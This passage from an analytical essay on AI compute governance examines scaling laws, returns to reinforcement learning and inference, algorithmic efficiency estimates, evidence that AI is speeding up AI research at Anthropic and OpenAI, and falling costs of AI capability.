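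The million-fold figure from Kaplan's law is for halving the total loss, including the part no model can remove, while the 49 to 90 times calculated above is for halving only the reducible part. Halving Chinchilla's total loss would be impossible, because about 92% of it is irreducible under the new constants. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the reducible part might be the more meaningful measure, and that even a small reduction in it could make a model much better.

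OpenAI's models give some support to this. Ord notes that GPT-3 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. By either set of constants, 70 times the compute roughly halves the reducible error. Each new model was clearly better than the last, so halving the reducible error may be worth a lot in practice. However, better data and methods also contributed, and the formula can't separate their effects from that of compute.

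Ord also replies to his own paradox that even if measures of quality rise slowly with spending, the value of that quality could rise much faster. A company that pays 70 times as much for a modest gain in accuracy still does well if the gain lets its model take over work that people now do. At the high end, he considers systems that could replace more than half of human labour. If returns were that large, it would make sense for a few companies to spend as much as they could.

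Both sides could be right, because the paradox is about cost and the reply is about value. The important point for regulation is that exponential growth in compute does not imply exponential growth in capability. If each tenfold increase in compute brings an equal gain in capability, exponential growth in compute produces linear progress. If compute growth then slows from 5 to 2.5 times a year, progress slows to 57% of its earlier pace. A 70-fold increase, the size of the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, takes 2.6 years at the faster rate and 4.6 years at the slower one.

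### How the measure changes the picture

The same improvement can look linear, exponential or disappointing, depending on what one measures. Imagine an AI system that carries out tasks in many steps, where a single mistake ruins the whole task. Each generation makes half as many mistakes per step as the one before:

| Generation | Steps done correctly | 20-step tasks completed | Task length completed half the time |
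|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 12% | 7 steps |
| 2 | 95% | 36% | 14 steps |
| 3 | 97.5% | 60% | 27 steps |
| 4 | 98.75% | 78% | 55 steps |

Progress seems to be running out when measured by accuracy per step, which rises by 5 points, then 2.5, then 1.25. But the success rate on 20-step tasks rises almost in a straight line at first, and the length of task a model can complete grows exponentially, doubling every generation. Real systems follow these patterns less neatly, because mistakes tend to cluster and a model can sometimes correct its own.

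The best measure depends on the policy question. If causing a certain harm takes many steps without a mistake, task length is the most informative measure, and slower gains in accuracy scores would be falsely reassuring. If an attacker can keep trying until something works, even a model with a low success rate may be dangerous. Kaplan and colleagues gave a similar warning about loss, comparing it to economic growth, which can look smooth in total without showing which technologies are behind it.

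### The pretraining frontier

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), Nicholas Caputo of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that pretraining may have a ceiling. He defines the "pretraining frontier" as the highest level of capability that developers with limited resources can reach by scaling up pretraining alone. He cites press reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs, and notes that the best models had clustered around GPT-4's level.

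One would also expect those reports if the scaling laws still held. The refitted formula predicts that ten times GPT-4's compute would lower the total loss by only about 1.5%. A company hoping for an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would probably be disappointed by a tenfold increase, even if the model performed exactly as predicted.

The limited supply of text is stronger evidence for a ceiling. Caputo cites an estimate that the world's total stock of text is about 300 trillion tokens, while leading models were using around 15 trillion. Hoffmann and colleagues project that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 292 trillion tokens and 1.75 × 10^28 FLOP, 35 times the compute used for Grok 4. The largest training run would reach that level in late 2027 if compute grows fivefold a year, or in mid-2029 if it grows 2.5-fold a year.

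Developers could run out of text sooner than that. They often train smaller models on far more text than the Chinchilla recipe recommends, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on more than 200 tokens per parameter, over ten times Chinchilla's ratio. At Llama's ratio, 300 trillion tokens would be enough for a run of only about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, five times the compute used to train Grok 4. But developers can reuse text, add images and video, or have models generate new training material, so they are more likely to face rising costs than a fixed limit.

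If pretraining stalled, other companies could catch up. Caputo expects the leaders would then need fewer of the scarce chips suited to pretraining, and the cost of reaching the frontier would fall. Regulators would have to watch many more developers. But the leaders might find something else to scale, which would restore the advantage of having the most compute. Caputo points to reasoning models as one possibility.

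### Returns to reinforcement learning

Developers train reasoning models largely through reinforcement learning, which gets much less information from each token than pretraining does. In pretraining, the model can learn from its prediction of every token, while in reinforcement learning an attempt at a task may run to thousands of tokens and receive a single score. A right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit. When the model succeeds only 1% of the time, the average is about 0.08 bits, because nearly every attempt gives the same result.

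Ord argues in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that reinforcement learning scales much worse than either pretraining or using more compute at inference. This is one analyst's conclusion, and outsiders can't easily check it for the largest models because companies publish little about how much compute they use for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's results for o1 fit the general pattern, since accuracy rose by roughly equal amounts each time OpenAI multiplied training compute by the same factor.

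Reinforcement learning can bring large early gains even if its returns to scale are poor. Suppose it starts at 1% of a model's training compute. Increasing it tenfold makes the whole training run only 9% larger. Another tenfold increase makes the run 83% larger again, and a third multiplies its size by 5.5. The first hundredfold increase therefore only about doubles the run, but once reinforcement learning makes up most of the compute, further increases enlarge the whole run almost in proportion. Progress from reinforcement learning could therefore be fast for a few years and then slow down, even if each tenfold increase kept bringing the same improvement.

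The gains also depend on the task. Caputo noted that the first reasoning models improved more in coding than in less clearly defined tasks such as writing, probably because a program can check whether code works. The rising ceiling that Zhang and colleagues found in mathematics fits this explanation, since mathematical answers can also be checked. A model's total training compute is therefore a less reliable guide to its abilities than it was when nearly all of it went into pretraining. Two models with the same total could differ widely in mathematics or coding, depending on how much of it their developers used for reinforcement learning and which tasks they chose.

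## Better algorithms and AI that does AI research

A better training method can do the same job as a larger cluster. If it lets a developer reach a given level of performance with a third of the compute, the developer can save two thirds of the chips, or use them all and get a model that would previously have needed three times as many. Researchers combine both kinds of progress in a single quantity:

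effective compute = physical compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year

Algorithmic efficiency means how little compute it takes to reach a given level of performance. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts better data and training techniques, as well as better algorithms, as efficiency gains. If physical compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold, and efficiency gains account for about 40% of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

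### Measuring efficiency

Nobody can observe efficiency directly, so researchers infer it from the progress that growth in compute doesn't explain. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this by adding time to a scaling law. In simplified form, they let each parameter and each training token count for more as the years pass:

L = E + A/(N × e^(g_N × t))^α + B/(D × e^(g_D × t))^β

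Here t is the number of years since the base year, and g_N and g_D are the rates at which better methods increase the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of data. The other symbols have the same meanings as in the Chinchilla formula. Because training compute is proportional to N × D, the overall growth rate of efficiency is g_N + g_D.

Using their preferred model, Ho and colleagues estimate that better pretraining methods double effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means effective compute grows by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. Later work usually rounds the factor to three.

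This approach can miss real progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers have to work hard just to keep faster chips and larger clusters busy. If a company's chips run at 30% of peak speed both before and after a big expansion, an outsider sees more compute and no algorithmic progress, even though the expansion depended on new software.

### Why the estimates differ

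Published estimates vary from 1.5 to 60 times a year, mostly because they measure different things. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) collect several of them in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) studied pretraining, as Ho and colleagues did earlier. Parker Whitfill and colleagues (2025) and Anson Ho (2026) estimated the gain from the whole training process, including post-training. Epoch AI's December 2025 estimate has a very wide range. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimated how quickly the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls once some developer has reached it.

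| Estimate | Gain a year | What it covers | Time for the compute needed to fall 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5× | Pretraining | 11.4 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier scale | 2.5× | Pretraining | 5.0 years |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2.7× | Pretraining | 4.7 years |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | Whole process | 3.7 years |
| Epoch AI | About 6× | Capability across benchmarks | 2.6 years |
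| Ho (2026) | 10× | Whole process | 2.0 years |
| MIRI | 16–60× | Catching up | 1.1–1.7 years |

The last column assumes that each rate continues. The compute needed for a capability that now takes 10^26 FLOP would fall to 10^24 FLOP in two years on one estimate and in more than a decade on another.

Post-training probably explains much of the gap between the lower and middle estimates. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, had about the same pretraining loss as its older GPT-4o. But o1 scored 142.5 and GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, makes the comparison in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the scores.

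Cunningham and colleagues estimate that multiplying effective compute by e (about 2.7) raises a model's ECI score by roughly 6.5 points. At that rate, the 15.5-point gain from GPT-4o to o1 is equivalent to multiplying effective compute by about 11, and a measure based on pretraining loss would not capture any of this gain. The conversion is rough, partly because o1 also used more compute for reinforcement learning and for each answer.

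MIRI's figures are high because the first developer to reach a new level of capability often uses far more compute than it needed to. The figures also depend on which models count as the first to reach each level. Grok 3 and Meta's Llama models, for instance, are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with a lot of compute. One critic expects that leaving such models out would bring MIRI's result close to earlier estimates.

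The gain may also depend on the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues found faster progress at frontier scale than at small scale, which can happen when a new method changes the exponent in a scaling law. If the saving grows with the 0.1 power of compute, a method that halves the compute needed for a 10^20 FLOP run would cut it to a quarter at 10^23 FLOP. If most progress were like this, small developers would gain much less than large ones.

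Cunningham and colleagues seem too confident in regarding this dependence on scale as conclusively shown. The experiments used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, and critics object to extending the result another five orders of magnitude. In the online discussion *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply from the Gundlach side also says that the work covers only innovations from 2012 to mid-2023, which leaves out recent reinforcement learning. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest another explanation for the pattern, which is that developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning them. In that case, research might change direction if compute stopped growing.

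### Claude models under 10^26 FLOP

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. That is less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish said that these models included some that had advanced the frontier, and that some had used far less compute. He attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms and argued that compute tracks progress at the frontier less closely than people expect.

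McCandlish gave no figures for individual models and did not explain how he counted compute, so the total may or may not include reinforcement learning, the generation of synthetic data, and the training of larger models from which smaller ones learned. He also said only "most," so Anthropic's largest models may have exceeded 10^26. No outsider has checked the claim. But he wants laws to apply from a lower level of compute, which would cover more of Anthropic's own models, so he was probably not trying to avoid regulation.

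Even if the statement is exactly right, Anthropic's training compute may have grown a lot. In a message that Willison (2025) recorded, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At $2 per H100-hour and 30% of peak speed, $20 million to $50 million buys between 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. A model just under 10^26 FLOP could therefore have used about four to nine times as much compute.

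Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they convert to about 12 times the effective compute. If Opus 4.8 used just under 10^26 FLOP, better methods would have to account for only a factor of 1.3 to 3. If it used no more compute than 3.7 Sonnet, they would account for the whole factor of 12. McCandlish's statement is consistent with both cases. A compute figure for even one model would do much to settle how much better methods contributed.

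### Who benefits from better methods

Greater efficiency spreads existing capabilities and also advances the frontier. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes an access effect, in which more developers can afford a given level of performance, and a performance effect, in which every developer gets more performance from the same budget. A large developer therefore tends to reach a new capability first, and smaller ones reach it later.

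Suppose a dangerous capability takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train with today's methods. One developer can use 10^26 FLOP and another only 10^24. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the large developer reaches the capability after one year and the small one after just over five. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, they reach it after about six months and two and a half years. In both cases, when the small developer reaches the capability, the large one can train a model with 100 times the effective compute that the capability requires.

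In this example a government gets some warning, because it can study the capability at one company before many others have it. But smaller developers' budgets usually grow too, which shortens the delay. If a follower has 1/k of the leader's compute, then

lag in years = ln k ÷ ln(yearly growth in the follower's compute × yearly growth in efficiency)

With a tenfold gap, compute growing fivefold and efficiency threefold, the lag is ln 10 ÷ ln 15, or about ten months.

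In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed the best models by about three months on average, measured on the ECI. At the growth rates above, a three-month lag means the leader has only about twice the follower's effective compute. Several companies that release open-weight models have far smaller budgets than a twofold gap would suggest, so something else must be helping them. They may learn from published methods or from the outputs of the leaders' models. They may also tune their models to the benchmarks, in which case the true lag is longer than estimated.

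A lag measured from public releases also leaves out what the leading developers have not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* describes three Anthropic models that were unreleased in November 2026, one of which had finished training in July. And followers benefit only from methods that spread. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) says that secret algorithms and proprietary data could make cheaper models catch up much more slowly, although it predicts that they will catch up in the long run if any progress is shared.

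### When AI speeds up AI research

Better AI systems can help researchers find better algorithms, which then produce better AI systems. People call this recursive self-improvement, especially when AI systems develop their own successors. Kaplan argues that companies must avoid it when humans don't oversee it.

Cunningham and colleagues ask when a feedback loop in AI research would produce a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers and training compute. Even AI that fully automated research might not achieve this, because new ideas tend to get harder to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort.

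Their condition multiplies three numbers:

r × s × k > 1

- r is the return on research, the percentage growth in algorithmic efficiency for each 1% growth in research effort.
- s is the proportional increase in research effort when the company's AI improves by one ECI point.
- k is the number of ECI points a model gains when effective compute is multiplied by e.

Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both grown roughly threefold a year (ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1). They set k at 6.5. The condition then holds if s is above about 0.15, that is, if each extra ECI point makes research at least about 15% more productive.

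A 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 ECI points to the next model. If each point adds 15% to research effort, effort rises by about 1%, just enough for efficiency to keep growing at the same rate. Growth speeds up if effort rises by more than that, and gradually slows if effort rises by less and the company doesn't add people or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual response from a survey in the system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff said that using Claude made them four times as productive. That works out to about 9% per point over the 16 ECI points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the return is rising, so an average over two years may understate the current value.

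The result is sensitive to the efficiency estimate. If efficiency grows sixfold a year while research effort triples, r is 1.6 and the threshold falls to 9.4%, almost the same as the estimated response. If efficiency grows tenfold, the threshold is 7.3% and the condition already holds. But research effort may have grown much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues cite an OpenAI statement from July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort grew fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, the threshold would be 23%. Researchers can use the calculation to decide what to measure, but not yet to determine whether AI companies meet the condition.

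A loop below the threshold still speeds up research. At 9% per point, the product of the three numbers is about 0.56. If human researchers and experimental compute kept growing at their old pace, efficiency in the model would eventually grow about 2.3 times as fast as it would without AI help (1 ÷ (1 − 0.56)). This excludes the further boost from growth in training compute.

### Whether research needs more chips

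AI systems could supply a huge amount of research labour, but researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and compute are close substitutes, a company with many AI researchers can make progress with fewer experiments by choosing them better. If they are strong complements, the extra researchers mostly wait for chips, and the feedback loop between better AI and faster AI research weakens as labour becomes abundant.

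In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) used data from leading AI companies to test whether compute and labour are substitutes or complements. In their baseline model, the two were substitutes. They were complements in a second version, which accounted for realistic experiments needing more compute each year as frontier models grow. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

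The choice between the two versions depends on how large experiments must be to be informative. OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the largest training runs grew about fivefold. If only frontier-sized experiments are informative, the company could run slightly fewer each year, but it could run many more if small ones are good enough.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) gives some support to the second view. It catalogues innovations behind recent language models and estimates the compute used to develop each one. Some required training large models, while others, such as new ways of dividing a training run across a cluster, took few operations but many chips at once. A developer limited to eight H100 chips could still have produced about half of the innovations. But the estimates may leave out the compute used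 on failed ideas, and a method that works in a small model can still perform worse than expected in a large one.

Besides chips, progress may be limited by the parts of training that AI improves slowly. If two processes each use half the compute, AI that improves only one of them can cut the total by at most half. Some processes also have a natural limit. Software that already gets 50% of a chip's peak speed can at most double that share. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, periods of fast progress that may end when the easy parts are done.

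They also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with research on algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. AI might get rapidly better at coding and mathematics while improving slowly at work that is hard to judge. A regulator worried about cyberattacks should care about faster progress in narrow capabilities even if progress in broad ones never speeds up.

### Evidence from inside the companies

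Anthropic has published the most evidence of a feedback loop, though most of it is self-assessment. According to The Decoder, its developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before they had coding agents. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The fourfold figure comes from a survey of 130 employees, and the company thinks the true figure is somewhat lower.

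Faster coding speeds up research only to the extent that coding was slowing it down. If coding took half of a researcher's time, writing code eight times faster makes the whole job about 1.8 times faster. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, which is a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has tried to estimate how much more researchers achieve because of the growth in code, but he notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

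Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", which rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. Outsiders have good reason to treat such reports carefully. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The problems included the sample size and wording of a staff survey.

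METR then spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It published the results on 5 November, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

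METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration in AI capabilities. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough estimate that about 80% of the acceleration comes from using AI in research. AI helped mainly by assisting people rather than working alone. This is the best available evidence that capabilities can improve faster without faster growth in compute, and a government that watched only training compute would have missed the acceleration.

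But the evidence has large gaps. Anthropic removed from the public version most of what METR found most informative. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, McCandlish defends this by saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. In informal polls, staff using the newest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considers these polls very weak evidence. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

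Reasoning models may also explain much of the acceleration in AI progress in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of four capability measures, and that a separate, steeper trend for reasoning models fit those three best. Reasoning models explain METR's finding less well, because METR's baseline period already includes many of them.

A doubled rate of progress does not show that the loop has become self-sustaining, because Cunningham and colleagues' model allows a speed-up of that size well below the threshold for a self-sustaining loop. Progress that kept accelerating while the number of researchers and the amount of compute grew no faster would be stronger evidence. METR saw no clear evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in that assessment, and its view of the bottlenecks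 changed several times during the investigation.

OpenAI's data also show an acceleration, but its cause is less certain. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on its internal code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Pachocki attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports Toby Ord's worry that the change may be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test dataset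 is small.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, is sceptical that a runaway loop has begun. In his reading, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the results of OpenAI's models on the company's real research tasks are flat. METR's finding concerns well-specified tasks at a different company, so he and METR could both be right. AI might be making researchers much faster at work they can define clearly while adding little to the harder job of deciding what to try next.

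## Compute spent when models are used

A trained model can do more when it has more compute. Its user can let it reason for longer or make many attempts at one task, which researchers call inference scaling. The user can also run many copies at once on different tasks. Inference scaling improves the best answer a model can produce, while extra copies produce more work of the same quality. Both need the same chips, so a company that uses more compute on each answer can run fewer copies.

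### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it can use them to check its work or switch approaches. The steps are made of tokens, so longer reasoning takes more compute. OpenAI published a chart of o1's accuracy on the AIME, a difficult school mathematics contest, at different levels of inference compute. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a 100-fold increase in compute raised accuracy from around 20% to around 80%, or about 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase.

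In the same results, a 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning raised accuracy only from around 33% to around 66%. This is the main basis for Toby Ord's view that reinforcement learning scales poorly. He concludes that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference would take roughly 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. That estimate is sensitive to small differences in slope. He treats the reinforcement learning line as exactly half as steep as the inference line, but the approximate readings above give about 4,000 instead. Epoch AI also thinks reinforcement learning has probably become more efficient since o1.

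OpenAI left the compute figures off the chart, so it doesn't show how much compute the gain took. Some results have been very expensive. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of OpenAI's o3 in its high-compute setting at about $3,000 per task on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

Extra inference compute can partly replace training compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites work by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI suggesting that ten times the inference compute can help as much as 3 to 10 times the pretraining compute. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP performs like one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times as much inference compute. At the low end of the range, the same increase would match only about 80 times the training compute (3^4). The gains also tend to level off after a few tenfold increases,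 and going further takes substantial research and engineering.

Repeated attempts work differently. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and a 99% chance in about 460. The compute needed rises in proportion to the number of attempts. Repeated attempts only help if someone can tell which one worked, as a programmer can by running tests or a hacker by getting into a system. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, so it overstates the chance of success if a model misunderstands a task and fails in the same way every time. Still, Epoch AI notes that Ord's estimates mostly leave out repeated attempts, so the full returns to inference compute may be higher than the o1 chart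 suggests.

### How many copies could run at once

Since training takes about six operations per parameter per token and running a model about two, hardware that has trained a model on D tokens could generate 3D tokens in the same time, whatever the model's size. If the training run lasted T seconds and each copy writes v tokens a second, then

copies = 3D ÷ (T × v)

If a training run processes 15 trillion tokens in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the same chips could in principle generate 45 trillion tokens in another 100 days, or 5.2 million a second. That is enough to run about 52,000 copies of the model at 100 tokens a second each, much faster than a person can write, or about 520,000 copies at 10 tokens a second.

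Ord cites a higher estimate from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who expects a developer to be able to run "millions" of copies. Running a million copies at 10 tokens a second would, by the formula, require a 100-day run on about 29 trillion tokens. At 100 tokens a second, it would require ten times as many tokens, close to the world's estimated stock of text.

The calculation assumes that chips are as busy when they run a model as when they train it. Chips are harder to keep busy when running a model, because it produces its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chips must read the model's parameters from memory, along with a stored record of the conversation so far. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), a model of this process fitted to 111 test runs implies that chips reach about 65% of their peak calculating speed but only 30% of their peak memory speed.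 Long documents make the problem worse. With 128,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, the same chips would generate about a fortieth as much text as with 8,000 tokens of input.

The formula also leaves out the compute a model needs to read its input. If a copy reads eight tokens for every one it writes, and each token takes two operations per parameter, the 52,000 copies become about 5,800. Reusing earlier processing would bring the number back up, as would speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. Epoch AI estimates that speculative decoding raises total output by 1.6 to 2 times. A company may also own far more hardware than it used for the training run.

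Counting operations per second can also give the wrong growth rate, because memory matters so much. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped worldwide through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier agents at once, or billions of agents based on efficient open models.

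Thousands of copies of a model are not equivalent to the same number of workers, because they share its weaknesses and many jobs are hard to split into parts that the copies can do separately. Epoch AI argues that the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results might hold back even millions of virtual researchers. Inference scaling also reduces the number of copies that can run at once. If each copy needs 100 times as much compute to do its task properly, the hardware in the example runs 520 copies instead of 52,000.

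### Who gets the most capable AI, and when

A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its customers, but someone has to pay for inference every time the model is used. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord argues that this could change who benefits from advanced AI, because if the best results need a lot of inference, they go to the people who can afford it. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, about Andy Warhol's remark that the president and a bum on the street corner drink the same Coke. He thinks rich and poor people no longer get the same AI, and pointed to a new OpenAI tier that cost ten times as much.

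High running costs could also delay the effects of a new capability. The first AI system able to do a particular job as well as a person might cost more to run than the person's wages, so companies would have little reason to adopt it widely. Ord suggests that policymakers and safety researchers could use the delay to study it. Models would also be less worth stealing, because a thief would still have to pay to run them, and open-weight models would matter less for the same reason. Ord made these last two points more cautiously in his October 2025 version, a technical report for the research organisation GovAI, which says the importance of model weights would fall only "somewhat".

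Epoch AI accepts that running costs can be significant at first but doubts that they stay high. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it costs $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Costs fall because chips get cheaper and developers find ways to generate each token with less computation. Developers also train small models to imitate the reasoning of larger ones, a process called distillation, and teach models to reason more briefly.

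In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch warns that such comparisons may overstate what small models can do, because these models tend to do better on benchmarks than on other work. It also warns that a model below a certain size may never be a good general-purpose agent.

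Ord is mostly describing the best AI available at any time, while Epoch AI is mostly describing a fixed level of ability. Gundlach and colleagues found both patterns: the price of a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, while the cost of running the frontier models of the day rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. A person with a small budget therefore gets steadily better AI but remains behind people who can pay more. A chip shortage could widen the gap. Epoch expects one if demand keeps outgrowing supply, and thinks it would raise the price of frontier models while everyday users moved to smaller ones.

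The more serious challenge to Ord is that the period when AI costs more than people may be short, or may not happen at all. If an AI system starts at ten times the human wage and its cost falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, the period lasts only 12 to 17 months. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that frontier models cost about 3% of what a human would on tasks at the edge of their ability, where they succeed half the time. That share hasn't risen as models have improved. Retrying failed tasks would raise it to only about 6%, although checking the results could cost much more.

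Bills can also rise because models use more compute on bigger jobs, just as people take longer over them. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from using more compute on the same job to get a better result. If bigger jobs account for most of the increase, recent progress depends less on ever higher spending than Ord's argument suggests.

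### Falling prices and conflicting measurements

Estimates of how quickly AI is getting cheaper differ widely. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compared 21,024 published prices with a measure of capability built from benchmark scores. It found that the price per token for a given level of capability fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%, but showed no clear fall in the first seven months of 2026. In September 2026, however, Epoch AI reported that the cost of a given level of performance had fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill.

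| Estimate | What it measures | Fall in a year | Time to fall 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | List price per token at constant capability, across models on sale | 1.7× | 9 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of a given benchmark score | 5–10× | 2–2.9 years |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | Cost of reaching a given capability | 5–10× | 2–2.9 years |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Cost of a given level of performance | 13× | 1.8 years |

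The estimates differ partly because they count different models. Zhu's main index covers the whole market, while the higher estimates mostly follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score. That can't explain the whole difference, because when Zhu followed the cheapest of the more capable models, the price still fell by only 37% or 57% a year, depending on how capable a model had to be. Prices per token also don't reflect any saving from using fewer tokens. In the FrontierMath comparison, that saving was nearly ninefold and accounted for the whole fall in cost.

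The estimate also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Zhu could check nine of the ten main benchmarks for signs that models had seen the questions in training, and six showed a pattern consistent with it. Without those six, the estimated fall in price was 29% a year, and the interval included zero. But Zhu's main index gives every listing equal weight, even if hardly anyone uses the model. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, a version weighted by tokens fell about 20-fold in a year, with an interval from about 5-fold to nearly 60-fold. The sample was small and came from one marketplace, but it suggests that the price of the models people used may have fallen much faster than the average.

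The evidence conflicts most directly on the price of a completed task, which is what most users care about. Epoch finds that this price falls 13-fold a year, while Zhu can't establish any fall. Zhu's data are weak on this point because Zhu applies token counts measured in mid-2026 to earlier months and covers only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier. Zhu accepts that the data can't test Epoch's result. Epoch's estimate is better supported for benchmark tasks, but how well it applies to ordinary work is uncertain.

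Epoch AI measures a 49% annual rise in chips' performance per dollar, which explains only about 15% of a 13-fold fall on a logarithmic scale. Most of the improvement seems to come with new models. In Zhu's data, the list prices of models already on sale fell only about 7% a year, and half of the total decline came in February and September 2025, when the data first included cheap, capable models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano.

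### Inference inside AI companies

The GovAI report mainly argues that extra inference affects governance differently depending on whether companies use it to serve customers or to train better models. A developer can use a lot of compute to produce good answers, then train a model to give similar answers with much less. It can then repeat the process with the improved model.

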